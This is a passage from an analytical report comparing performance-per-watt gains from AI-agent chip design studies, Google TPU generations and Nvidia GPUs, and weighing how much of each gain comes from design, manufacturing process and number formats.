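It is unclear how much of this gain comes from newer chips. The paper's method description limits the main comparison to one hardware generation, but its results section attributes part of the gain to the B200, the successor to the H100. The 1.93 figure therefore reflects both better combinations and better manufacturing.

It also comes from one run of 100 evaluations. Two runs of 50 evaluations averaged 1.71. With 100 evaluations, random search reached 1.51 and hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small changes and keeps the improvements, reached 1.65. Most of the improvement over the H100 facility therefore didn't require an agent. With a weaker language model, the system averaged 0.87, which is worse than the H100 facility.

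### Gains over rival search methods

Simulating a design usually takes far longer than choosing it, so researchers have long tried to run fewer simulations. Kumar, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues introduced PRIME, which learns from a log of designs that earlier searches simulated, in *Data-Driven Offline Optimization for Architecting Hardware Accelerators* (2021). They reported that its designs were 1.2 to 1.5 times better than those from searches that ran the simulator as they went, and that it used 93% to 99% less simulation time.

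Language models can also reduce the number of simulations a search needs, because they can use more of the simulator's output. A conventional search uses little more than a final score, but a simulator can also report where the time went, which memories were full and which multipliers were idle. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) passes these reports to three agents: one finds the part of the network that causes the delay, one works out why, and one proposes a change to the hardware.

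Beacon designs accelerators made of several chiplets, which are small dies that work together in one package. The chiplets can have different amounts of arithmetic hardware and memory. A full simulation takes tens of minutes, so a search can run only tens of trials, far fewer than conventional methods need.

An example with two chiplets and 324 possible designs shows how the language model saves time. Bayesian optimisation tried a chiplet with 16,000 multipliers but only 2 MB of memory, and it scored poorly. The score didn't show whether the multipliers or the memory caused the problem, so the search stayed near 4,000 multipliers for a long time. It first combined 16,000 multipliers with 8 MB of memory after more than 65 trials, and found the best design on trial 86. The language model used the first report to identify which calculation was limiting the chip, chose 16,000 multipliers with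 8 MB, and found the best design on trial 5. At half an hour per trial, that is two and a half hours instead of 43.

Both methods ended with the same design, so the agent's only advantage here was speed. In larger design spaces, a search runs out of trials before it finds the optimum, so a faster method also ends with a better design. With the same limited number of trials, Beacon lowered a combined score for latency, energy and cost by 25.1% to 93.5% compared with random search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning, a gain of 1.3 to 15 times. The range is wide partly because some of the other methods did very badly with so few trials, as Bayesian optimisation did in DOSA's tests.

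CriticNPU, a system by He and colleagues, runs fewer simulations by skipping designs that it predicts won't beat the best one so far. A language model proposes the designs, and the system uses only the roofline formula to make the predictions. After each simulation, it corrects the formula for the share of peak speed that each type of operation reached.

The tests covered six language models, each in 16 deployment settings. CriticNPU found a design with the lowest latency, or tied for it, in 74% of the settings for prefill, when a model processes its prompt, and in 87.5% for decode, when it generates the answer. It used about half as many simulator runs as competing methods, some of which also used language models. These percentages do not measure how much better the winning designs were.

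LUMINA (2026), which explores GPU designs, also has a language model analyse bottlenecks. According to Sharan and colleagues, it showed that a search using this kind of reasoning needs fewer samples to find strong designs.

### An accelerator in 80 hours

A search over parameters produces a list of settings. Engineers still have to write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip's logic does in each clock cycle, then test it and turn it into a physical layout. AI agents have begun to do this work too.

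*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system of agents from the company Verkor. In December 2025, an earlier version built a simple processor in 12 hours. The 2026 version built VerTQ, an accelerator for one part of running a language model, in about 80 hours.

While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. VerTQ sits between the processor and the memory, compresses this cache by a factor of 4.3 and computes attention directly on the compressed data. The compression method, TurboQuant, came from Google researchers, and the agents started from the researchers' publications and an existing software version. Verkor's instructions, about a page long, fixed the target device, the clock speed and the number format, and suggested where in the system the accelerator should sit. The agents explored possible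 structures, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced the layout.

The layout is for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and it runs at 125 MHz. Krishna and colleagues give only an estimated area, 5.7 square millimetres, for a dedicated chip on a 16 nm process. They do not report sending a finished design to a factory (tape-out). They tested the accelerator in simulation with data from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Because they had few simulation servers, the only test of all 36 layers of the model covered 64 tokens of text.

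The paper doesn't compare VerTQ's speed or performance per watt with any other accelerator's, so VerTQ is evidence of how quickly an accelerator can be designed, not of how large the gains are. The same system also designed a much smaller circuit, a 32-bit floating-point adder, which comes closest to showing a gain. It reached 896 MHz on an FPGA, a higher clock speed than AMD's commercial version, but used slightly more logic.

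### Gains over a reference design

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) provides the missing baseline. It tests four agents, based on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6. In its twelve building tasks, an agent writes RTL for an accelerator that runs a small language model, such as a version of Qwen3.5, Gemma or Llama. Some tasks supply a working accelerator to adapt, while others supply little more than definitions of how the parts should connect.

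Such a circuit is hard to check because errors can stay hidden. An accelerator that runs a language model reuses stored results from earlier tokens, so it can save a wrong value and still produce the right tokens for a while. In a small faulty circuit the team built, the stored data was wrong at step 2, but the first wrong token came at step 6. The benchmark therefore checks both the stored values and the output against an exact reference, using test data the agents have not seen.

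In the other half of the benchmark, an agent receives a correct design and tries to improve it. An attempt counts as a success only if the new design still works, is at least 5% faster and uses at most 2% more logic. The limit on logic prevents an agent from gaining speed simply by making the circuit bigger. Each agent made 96 attempts on each of four designs. The overall score multiplies the share of building attempts that passed, averaged over the twelve tasks, by the share of improvement attempts that succeeded:

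| Model | Built correctly | Improved | Score | Median speed gain | Median gain in performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52% | 48% | 25.0 | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| Sol 5.6 | 62% | 39% | 24.5 | 17.0% | 13.4% |
| Astra 6 | 52% | 32% | 16.8 | 12.9% | 10.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 57% | 29% | 16.5 | 12.2% | 10.0% |

The medians cover only successful attempts, defined as those that gained at least 5%. Of the 1,536 attempts, 569 (37%) succeeded. Another 571 ended without a working design, although every attempt started from one. Including time spent on unsuccessful attempts, each improved design took between 25 and 43 hours of agent time.

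To check the gains, Wang and colleagues also laid out the agents' working designs for an FPGA, and 495 of the 569 successes still met the rule at the clock speeds they achieved. For a sample of eight agent designs and three reference designs, power measured on a board was within 4% of the estimate. These gains are better supported than those in most search studies, but much smaller. The team's own optimised versions of two of the starting designs gained 12% in speed and about 8% in performance per watt on the board, so the agents' gains are roughly the size of those from ordinary tuning.

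Sharan's study used a simulator in which every permitted set of parameters is a functioning chip. But AIChipBench shows that an agent that writes RTL can break the circuit, and the tests may miss it. When Wang and colleagues tested 69 accepted designs on new sequences and conditions, 45 of them failed at least once within the number of steps the original tests had covered.

Both studies found that agents do much better when they have information about where to look. In Sharan's experiment, this information came from parameter names or a critic's comments. In AIChipBench, the most useful information was the location of the first wrong stored number. On three of the building tasks, agents that learned only which outputs were wrong produced 144 acceptable designs in 384 attempts. When agents also learned the location of the first error, they produced 295, and agent time per acceptable design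 fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

### Gains over a CPU core

Several agent projects have worked on general-purpose processors (CPUs) instead of AI accelerators. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) used agents to write new features for BOOM, an open-source processor core. The modified core was faster within its limits on clock speed and area, and it ran a standard set of test programs, totaling more than 25 trillion instructions, without failing. *CHIA* also cites ArchAgent, a system by Gupta and colleagues (November 2025) that is unrelated to Emani and Manjusha's system of the same name. It produces rules for deciding which data a cache should discard, and these beat the best earlier rules in the setting of established design competitions.

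Among these agent projects, a CPU called Frostbite has the largest gain in performance per watt. *Introducing Frostbite* (Architect Labs, 2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing CPU core. Architect Labs' agents developed the instruction set, compiler, RTL and final layout, but the company has not manufactured the chip.

Frostbite runs programs as interaction nets, which are graphs that the processor computes by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order or all at once. In an ordinary program, the instructions share one memory, and the processor has to work out which instructions depend on each other as it runs them. One small puzzle takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of dependent rewrites is only 262, so about 12 can happen at a time. Each value also has a single owner, so the chip can keep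 data in small memories close to where it is used and needs less circuitry to keep shared data consistent.

The agents tuned the design on ten of the 25 test programs, and Architect Labs kept the other 15 for the final evaluation. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports a gain of 3.83 times on those 15. The average over all 25 is 4.59 times, so the ten tuned programs must have gained about 6 times. The 3.83 figure is the better guide to other programs, though it may still be too high for large ones. Architect Labs shrank several of the programs to a 64th of their usual size to save simulation time, and small programs fit more easily into small local memories.

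Architect Labs describes the baseline as a modern "superscalar" CPU, while Downing describes it as an in-order core. Both descriptions can be correct, because a superscalar core can start several instructions at once, and an in-order core starts them in the order the program lists them. When one instruction waits for data, the later ones usually wait too. The fastest CPUs avoid much of this waiting by running instructions out of order, which takes more chip area and power.

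For AI chips, a simple in-order core is a weak baseline because it has to fetch and decode instructions for every few calculations, while a TPU's systolic array carries out thousands of multiplications per instruction. On neural networks, the first TPU already had at least 17 times the performance per watt of Intel's Haswell server processor. Haswell is a different kind of CPU, so the comparison is inexact, but a gain of about four times would not close that gap. AI accelerators also already have Frostbite's main advantages, which are doing many calculations at once and keeping memory close to the arithmetic. Only two of the 25 test programs, matrix multiplication and convolution, are core operations of neural networks.

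### Larger gains or faster design?

The table groups the main results by baseline. Gains above 1× are improvements, whether the underlying measure is one that should rise or fall.

| Study | Baseline | Metric | Gain | Modelled or measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing AI chips** | | | | |
| Lin and colleagues (NAAS) | Edge TPU | Speed | 2.6× | Modelled |
| Lin and colleagues (NAAS) | Edge TPU | Energy | 1.1× | Modelled |
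| Sharan and colleagues | Nvidia H200 | Speed | 1.06× | Modelled |
| Emani and Manjusha (ArchAgent) | Facility of Nvidia H100s | Speed at equal power | 1.93×, partly from newer chips | Modelled |
| **Template or reference designs** | | | | |
| *DOSA* | Hand-designed Gemmini | EDP | 1.82× | Modelled |
| Wang and colleagues (AIChipBench) | Working FPGA designs | Performance per watt | 1.10× to 1.13×, successes only | Modelled, with a sample measured |
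| **Rival search methods** | | | | |
| *DOSA* | Random search | EDP | 2.80× | Modelled |
| *DOSA* | Bayesian optimisation | EDP | 12.59× | Modelled |
| Li and colleagues (Beacon) | Three search methods | Latency, energy and cost combined | 1.3× to 15× | Modelled |
| **CPU core** | | | | |
| Architect Labs (Frostbite) | In-order CPU | Performance per watt | 4.59×, or 3.83× on untuned programs | Modelled |

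Agents have clearly made design faster, but there is little sign that they have made the gains larger. No agent result measured against an AI chip or accelerator exceeds the 2.4-fold gain of FAST's shared design over the die-shrunk TPU v3 in 2021–22. Beacon and Frostbite report larger gains, but over rival search methods and a CPU core.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because FAST had more freedom to change the chip and more room for improvement on the networks that TPU v3 ran badly. Sharan's agent could not change the memory bandwidth and worked on matrix multiplication, the task that GPUs already do best. The agents in AIChipBench had to keep the overall structure of the circuit and almost the same amount of logic. An agent with FAST's freedom might match or exceed its gains, but these studies did not test that.

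The evidence on search speed is more consistent. Beacon's agents needed 5 trials where Bayesian optimisation needed 86, CriticNPU roughly halved the number of simulator runs, and Emani and Manjusha's system passed hill climbing's final result after 18 of 100 evaluations. When simulations are scarce, faster search also yields somewhat better designs. After all 100 evaluations, the ArchAgent facility was 17% faster than the one hill climbing found.

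Design speed has begun to matter for commercial chips as well. OpenAI took its first AI chip, Jalapeño, from design to production in nine months, and credits its own models with speeding up the work. Krishna and colleagues put the usual time for a new chip at 18 to 36 months. OpenAI's partner, the experienced chip company Broadcom, may account for some of the speed, and there is no comparable chip designed without the models to show how much time they saved. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) describes improvements that the models made to individual circuits in the chip, which is closer to the tasks in AIChipBench than to a search for a new architecture.

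Krishna and colleagues found that as agents sped up their work, human review became the main bottleneck. Their only remedy so far was to have the designers set the limits on power, speed and area before the agents start.

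## How much does each TPU generation gain, and from what?

Performance per watt in Google's training TPUs has grown by a little over 2 times per generation on average, or about 1.4 times a year. The gains range from about 1.1 times to nearly 4 times, and the published figures mix measurements, peak specifications and company claims. The gain from TPU v3 to TPU v4 has the best evidence, because Google measured it on production applications and estimated how much of it came from design.

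### TPU v3 to TPU v4

TPU v3 entered service in 2018 and TPU v4 in 2020. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compared the two chips on eight of Google's production applications. TPU v4 was 2.1 times as fast on average and had 2.7 times the performance per watt. Both figures are measured, and the power measurement includes the chip and its HBM but not the host server.

| | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | Ratio |
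|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 16 nm | 7 nm | |
| Transistors | 10 billion | 22 billion | 2.2× |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 123 | 275 | 2.2× |
| External memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 1.3× |
| On-chip memory | 37 MiB | 170 MiB | 4.6× |
| Average power in use | 220 W | 170 W | 0.77× |

TPU v4 ran 2.1 times as fast as TPU v3 and drew 170 W instead of 220 W, which agrees with the reported 2.7-fold gain in performance per watt (2.1 × 220 ÷ 170 ≈ 2.7). Its peak speed is 2.2 times TPU v3's because it has twice as many multipliers and an 11% faster clock. Achieved speed rose almost as much as peak speed, even though external memory bandwidth rose by only a third.

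With equal numbers of chips, most of the applications ran 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast on TPU v4 as on TPU v3. Two recommendation models, which choose things like adverts and videos, ran about three times as fast. These models spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables, and TPU v4 has twice as many SparseCores, the small processors that do these lookups.

The eight applications include BERT but no large language models, which made up 31% of TPU v4's workload in October 2022. Google had not optimised those models for TPU v3 and did not have enough TPU v3 chips to train them in a reasonable time. The 2.7 figure is therefore weak evidence of the gain on large language models, which now dominate the workload.

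### How much of the gain came from design

Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues attribute about 40% of the improvement in performance per watt to technology and the rest to design. Their two examples of design improvements are clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock signal to idle circuits, and pipeline balancing, which divides work evenly between successive stages so that no stage holds up the others.

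A percentage of a multiple can mean more than one thing. If the two causes multiply, each gets its share as an exponent:

technology: 2.7^0.4 = 1.5

design: 2.7^0.6 = 1.8

If the shares add instead, technology contributes 0.7 of the 1.7 increase over the starting efficiency of 1, and design contributes 1.0. Moving the old design to the new process would then raise efficiency from 1 to 1.7, and the new design would raise it from 1.7 to 2.7, a further factor of 1.6. In the other order, the new design on the old process would raise efficiency to 2.0, and the new process would supply the remaining factor of 1.3.

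| Reading of the 40:60 split | Technology | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Shares multiply | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| Shares add, technology first | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| Shares add, design first | 1.3× | 2.0× |

The paper does not explain how Google arrived at the split, so any of these readings could be right. Modeling TPU v3 on the 7 nm process, or TPU v4 on the 16 nm one, would show which is correct. Even then, some changes would be hard to classify. For example, doubling the number of multipliers is a design decision, but the denser process made room for the extra ones.

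FAST's die-shrunk baseline suggests a larger role for manufacturing. FAST models TPU v3 on a newer process, where it needs only half its power budget, a gain of 2 times from process technology alone. If TPU v4 gained as much from its newer process, design would account for a factor of only 1.35. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because FAST modelled TDP on an unspecified process below 10 nm, but the estimate of 1.8 times for design may be too high.

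### What the on-chip memory added

The best evidence for the effect of a single design change concerns TPU v4's 128 MiB common memory, which its two cores share and TPU v3 lacks. Google's engineers ran the applications with this memory switched on and off. The memory made the chip 1.2 times as fast on average, so without it TPU v4 would have been about 1.75 times as fast as TPU v3 instead of 2.1 times. One network ran twice as fast with the memory on. It has small weights and runs in small batches, so it benefits greatly from memory faster than HBM.

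This test holds the chip and the process node constant, unlike the 40:60 split. But the memory takes up silicon even when it is switched off, so the 1.2 figure is the gain over leaving that area idle, not over the best use designers could have made of it without the memory.

The memory also saves power by reducing fetches from HBM. *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023) lists it as one of the factors that cut average power by 22% from TPU v3 to TPU v4, so the memory's own contribution is presumably smaller.

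Google also made a version of TPU v4 for running trained models, the TPU v4i, which is the closest human-designed counterpart to FAST's designs. According to Jouppi and Swing, TPU v4 has two of the v4i's cores and twice its HBM, so a v4i should have a peak of about 138 trillion operations per second, 12% more than TPU v3 gets from two cores. TPU v4's measured gain of 2.7 times is only a rough guide to the v4i's efficiency, since the chips have different memory and workloads.

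### Five generations of peak figures

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, cover a longer period. Ironwood, the seventh generation, dates from 2025. They report that peak performance per watt of TDP rose 30 times between TPU v2 in 2017 and Ironwood, including 6 times between TPU v5p and Ironwood. Their comparison has five chips and so four steps over eight years:

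average gain per step: 30^(1/4) = 2.3

average gain per year: 30^(1/8) = 1.5

The comparison leaves out Trillium, the sixth generation, because Google designed it mainly for inference (running trained models). Including Trillium would make five steps, with an average gain of 2.0 times each.

A change of number format accounts for a factor of two in the 30-fold gain. TPU v2's peak speed is in BF16, a 16-bit format, while Ironwood's is in FP8, an 8-bit format. Ironwood can perform 4,614 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 2,307 trillion in BF16. If BF16 is used for every chip, the total gain is 15 times, or an average of 2.0 times per step and 1.4 times per year, and the gain from TPU v5p to Ironwood falls from 5.6 times to 2.8.

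The shorter format is a real saving, but designers can't keep halving the format for long because each halving leaves fewer bits to represent a number.

TDP is partly a policy choice. According to Jouppi and Swing, TPU v4 typically draws about 200 watts, but Google set its TDP higher so that the chip would not have to slow down under heavy load. Extra power supply and cooling cost Google less than failing to meet its promised service levels. Setting a higher TDP lowers the peak performance per watt of TDP without changing the chip's actual efficiency.

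The next table shows each step separately. A pod is a group of TPUs that work together as one supercomputer. The bandwidth column gives a pod's total memory bandwidth divided by its TDP. The measured figures after TPU v4 come from Google's data centres.

| Step | Peak speed per TDP watt, as published | Peak speed per TDP watt, BF16 only | Memory bandwidth per TDP watt | Measured performance per watt |
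|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 to v3 | 1.8× | 1.8× | 0.9× | |
| TPU v3 to v4 | 2.7× | 2.7× | 1.5× | 2.7× |
| TPU v4 to v5p | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| TPU v5p to Ironwood | 5.6× | 2.8× | 1.5× | 3.7× |

TPU v2 and v3 are both 16 nm chips, so the 1.8x gain between them did not come from a new process node. TPU v3 has twice as many multiplier arrays and a clock about a third faster, and it relies on liquid cooling. But its memory bandwidth grew less than its power budget, so a network limited mainly by memory bandwidth would have gained little or nothing in efficiency.

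TPU v5p improved on TPU v4 more in memory and interconnect than in peak speed. It has 2.3 times the memory bandwidth, three times the HBM capacity and twice the speed on each link between chips. Its gain in peak speed is small for a new generation and comes from a clock about two-thirds faster, because the number of multipliers didn't change. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy of each operation grows with the square of the voltage.

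Over the whole eight years, memory bandwidth per watt of TDP rose only about 3 times, or 1.15 times a year. If memory bandwidth were its only limit, a language model generating one token at a time would have gained closer to 3 times than 30. FP8 doubles that gain by halving the size of the weights, and larger on-chip memories and larger batches help further.

### Gains measured in Google's data centres

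Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, calculate how much carbon dioxide Google's TPUs cause per operation. The calculation uses one month of power readings from the entire TPU fleet and includes the host servers and data-centre cooling.

For electricity alone, before any credit for purchases of carbon-free energy, the results in January 2026 were:

- TPU v4: 793 grams per 10¹⁸ operations
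- TPU v5p: 712 grams
- Ironwood: 195 grams

Huang and Patterson applied the same average emissions per unit of electricity to every chip, so the ratios between these numbers are also ratios of measured performance per watt. TPU v5p had 1.1 times the performance per watt of TPU v4, and Ironwood had 3.7 times that of TPU v5p.

The 3.7 figure lies between the peak gains of 2.8 times in BF16 and 5.6 times in FP8. Ironwood's achieved speed per chip was 5 times TPU v5p's, the same as the ratio of their BF16 peaks, so the two chips ran at a similar share of those peaks. The gain was 3.7 rather than 2.8 because Ironwood's energy use rose by a factor of only about 1.4, while its TDP rose by a factor of about 1.8.

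The chips were measured during normal use rather than in a controlled test. Each type of TPU ran whatever jobs Google had given it that month, and those jobs may have suited some chips better than others. Huang and Patterson also list FP8 among the reasons for the improvement, so some of the 3.7-fold gain may come from the shorter number format.

Multiplying the measured steps gives a total gain of about 11 times from TPU v3 to Ironwood (2.7 × 793 ÷ 195). This total is less exact than the individual steps because the TPU v4 comparison covers only the chip and its HBM, while the later comparisons cover the whole machine and its cooling.

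| Basis | Period | Total gain | Per step | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, with FP8 on Ironwood | TPU v2 to Ironwood, 8 years | 30× | 2.3× | 1.5× |
| Peak, BF16 only | TPU v2 to Ironwood, 8 years | 15× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| Measured | TPU v3 to Ironwood, 7 years | 11× | 2.2× | 1.4× |

Google says its data centres deliver six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, which also works out at 1.4 times a year. That figure includes improvements to buildings and software as well as new chips.

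### Whether design gains are running out

In 2019, Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued that specialised chips eventually hit an "accelerator wall". They said that designers remove most of the waste in the first couple of generations, and that most later gains come from Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Jouppi and colleagues replied in a 2026 paper that TPUs have got past this wall, since the peak speed of a whole TPU supercomputer rose 3,600-fold in eight years.

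That figure does not refute the argument, because it combines 36 times as many chips with 100 times the peak speed per chip, and half of the gain per chip comes from the move to FP8. Adding chips makes a supercomputer faster but not more efficient, and the TDP of the whole system rose 123-fold. The paper also does not separate the contributions of manufacturing and design to the gain per chip.

Its account of how TPUs changed tends to support Fuchs and Wentzlaff. Google kept the basic architecture of TPU v2 and mainly enlarged the parts and added more of them as manufacturing improved. Ironwood has two processor dies in one package and eight stacks of HBM, while TPU v5p has six stacks of an older type. On-chip memory grew much less than arithmetic capacity, partly because memory circuits have shrunk more slowly than logic circuits.

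Design produced substantial gains in the first two steps, 1.8 times for TPU v3 without a new node and probably between 1.3 and 2.0 times for TPU v4. Both came early in the product line, when Fuchs and Wentzlaff would expect them. Ironwood's gain of 3.7 times would test their argument, but the share due to design is unknown because there is no die-shrunk TPU v5p to compare it with.

### Trillium and gains without a new chip

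Trillium, the successor to TPU v5e, belongs to a second line of TPUs that Google describes as versatile, in contrast to the performance-optimised TPU v4, v5p and Ironwood. Google Cloud says Trillium is 67% more energy-efficient than TPU v5e and has 4.7 times the peak speed per chip, but does not state the workload behind the efficiency figure. If both figures refer to peak speed, a Trillium chip draws about 2.8 times as much power as a TPU v5e. Google Cloud also says Ironwood has 4 times Trillium's performance per chip, but this is a gain in speed, not in performance per watt.

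Huang and Patterson's data are roughly consistent with Google Cloud's figure of a 1.67-fold gain in performance per watt from TPU v5e to Trillium. In January 2026, TPU v5e caused 228 grams of carbon dioxide per 10¹⁸ operations and Trillium caused 125, a ratio of 1.8. This ratio doesn't measure performance per watt directly, because the totals include emissions from manufacturing.

Fifteen months earlier, the ratio was larger, at 2.6, with totals of about 400 grams for TPU v5e and 156 for Trillium. The gap then narrowed because Google used the older chip better. Its average utilisation rose by 72%, and its emissions per operation fell by 43%. That is an improvement of 1.75 times on chips already in service, about as much as Trillium's stated advantage in efficiency.

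Automated search can also produce gains of this kind. For TPU v4, Google's engineers used a program that searches for neural networks that fit the chip. One recommendation model had left the SparseCores idle about 25% of the time. The program moved work to them from the chip's main cores and made the model more than 10% faster, although engineers had already optimised it by hand. Jouppi and colleagues compare this gain with about half a year's work by a team of more than ten experts. An image network ran about 1.6 times as fast as a version from a search that ignored the hardware.

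The team also searched over ways to connect 512 chips and divide a model among them. For the main training phase of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, the best arrangement was 1.2 times as fast as an expert's choice. For another language model, the best arrangement was 2.3 times as fast as a novice's choice. The hardware stayed the same in all these cases, so the gains come on top of those from a new generation.

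### The eighth generation

In April 2026, Google announced separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) claim that both chips deliver "up to 2x better performance-per-watt" than Ironwood. This is the company's own figure and an upper limit, and Google has not said which workload or number format it applies to. In November 2026, Google Cloud still listed both chips as coming soon. Ironwood is already on sale, and SemiAnalysis published the first outside tests of it against Nvidia's GPUs in September.

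The number format could account for much of the claimed gain. TPU 8t is the first TPU to calculate directly in FP4, a 4-bit format, which doubles the speed of its multiplier arrays. Its peak of 12.6 quadrillion operations per second is in FP4:

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published peak (quadrillion operations per second) | 4.6 in FP8 | 12.6 in FP4 | 10.1 in FP4 |
| Gain over Ironwood, as published | | 2.7× | 2.2× |
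| Gain over Ironwood if FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 | | 1.4× | 1.1× |
| External memory bandwidth | 7,300 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |

Google's claim of nearly three times the computing power per pod also comes from comparing FP4 on TPU 8t with FP8 on Ironwood. A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips and a peak of 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 2.8 times Ironwood's 42.5 × 10¹⁸. With FP8 on both, the gain would be about 1.4 times. If the claim of "up to 2x" performance per watt is also based on comparing FP4 with FP8, TPU 8t may be hardly more efficient than Ironwood at the same precision.

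TPU 8i's speedup on real workloads is probably larger than its increase in arithmetic speed, because other changes also help when a model generates text. With three times Ironwood's on-chip memory, it can keep more of a language model's key-value cache on the chip and spend less time waiting for data from HBM. A new pattern of links between chips lets a message cross a group of 1,024 chips in at most 7 hops, compared with up to 16 in the grid used by earlier TPUs. A separate circuit combines results from different cores up to five times faster.

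TPU 8t makes the opposite trade-off, with 11% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood but a higher peak speed. This suits training, which uses large batches. Splitting the generation into two chips is itself a design gain, because neither chip needs all the hardware that the other's workload requires.

Google announced two more chips in November, but without a performance-per-watt multiple for either. Dotson (2026) explains in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that TPU 8tx reuses the architecture of TPU 8t and adds AMD host processors and hardware that isolates confidential data. TPU 8i Max, a double-sized version of TPU 8i, fits twice as much silicon into the same rack space. Google Cloud promises more computing power "per square foot and per watt", but doubling the silicon explains only the gain per square foot.

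## How much do GPUs and other custom chips gain per generation?

In 16-bit arithmetic, the peak performance per watt of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose by a factor of 1.8 from the A100 to the H100 and 1.5 from the H100 to the B200, but changed little from the B200 to Rubin, the 2026 generation. When each chip uses its smallest floating-point format, the factors for the same three steps are 3.7, 2.9 and about 2. In benchmarks on real models, the gain per generation ranges from a factor of about 1.1 to 30, depending on the workload, the response speed and the number of chips working together.

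### Nvidia's peak figures

Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second and exclude gains from sparsity, a feature that doubles the advertised peak by letting the chip skip zeros.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Process node | 7 nm | 5 nm | 4 nm | 3 nm |
| TDP | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W | 2,300 W |
| Peak speed in BF16 | 312 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
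| BF16 speed per watt | 0.78 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Gain over the previous chip | | 1.8× | 1.5× | 0.8× |
| Smallest floating-point format | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | FP4 |
| Peak speed in that format | 312 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Speed per watt in that format | 0.78 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 15 |
| Gain over the previous chip | | 3.7× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

The H100's figures come from *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a 2023 talk by Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) lists the B200's power as 1,000 to 1,200 watts. The table uses 1,200 watts, on the assumption that the chip needs that much to run at full speed. Rubin's BF16 speed comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*, and its FP4 speed comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*.

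Rubin's power is the least certain entry. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists two settings, about 1.8 and 2.3 kilowatts. If the chip could reach its full speed at the lower setting, its gain over the B200 would be 1.1 times in BF16 and 2.3 times in FP4. The total gain from the A100 to Rubin is therefore 2.2 to 2.8 times in BF16 and 20 to 25 times with the smallest formats.

Rubin gains so little in BF16 because Nvidia designed it for shorter number formats. According to SemiAnalysis, it has 224 cores instead of 160, a 25% faster clock, and matrix units twice as wide. Together, these changes make it 3.5 times as fast in FP4 and FP8, the only formats in which the wider units work. In BF16, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B200, while its power limit is 1.5 to 1.9 times as high.

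The measured gain also depends on the starting number format. The A100 could already multiply 8-bit integers at 624 trillion operations per second, so the gain from the A100 to the H100 is 1.8 times, not 3.7, when both are measured in 8-bit arithmetic, whether integer or floating-point. Memory bandwidth per watt grew slowly throughout, by about 1.9 times in total from the A100 to Rubin at its higher power setting.

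Between the B200 and Rubin, Nvidia released the B300, which is as fast as the B200 in FP8 and faster in FP4. Its TDP is 1,400 watts, so its performance per watt in BF16 is about 14% lower than the B200's.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally's 2023 talk also breaks down a longer run of gains. Between the K20X, a GPU from 2012, and the H100, peak speed on a single chip rose from 3.94 to 4,000 trillion operations per second. Dally attributes the increase to four causes:

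16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

The K20X did its deep-learning arithmetic in 32-bit numbers, and the H100 can use 8-bit ones. Multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both numbers cuts the energy to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the length twice, which gives the factor of 16.

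Complex instructions save energy because they do more arithmetic each time the chip fetches and decodes an instruction. On a GPU, fetching and decoding takes about 30 picojoules per instruction at the 45 nm process Dally uses for comparison. A 16-bit multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, takes 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy goes on overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third. It performs 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. The energy per operation falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, or 14 times, which is close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

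That instruction first appeared in the V100, whose peak speed was 5.9 times that of its predecessor, the P100. Dally counts both as 16 nm chips, so nearly all of this gain came from design.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extends the calculation to the B200:

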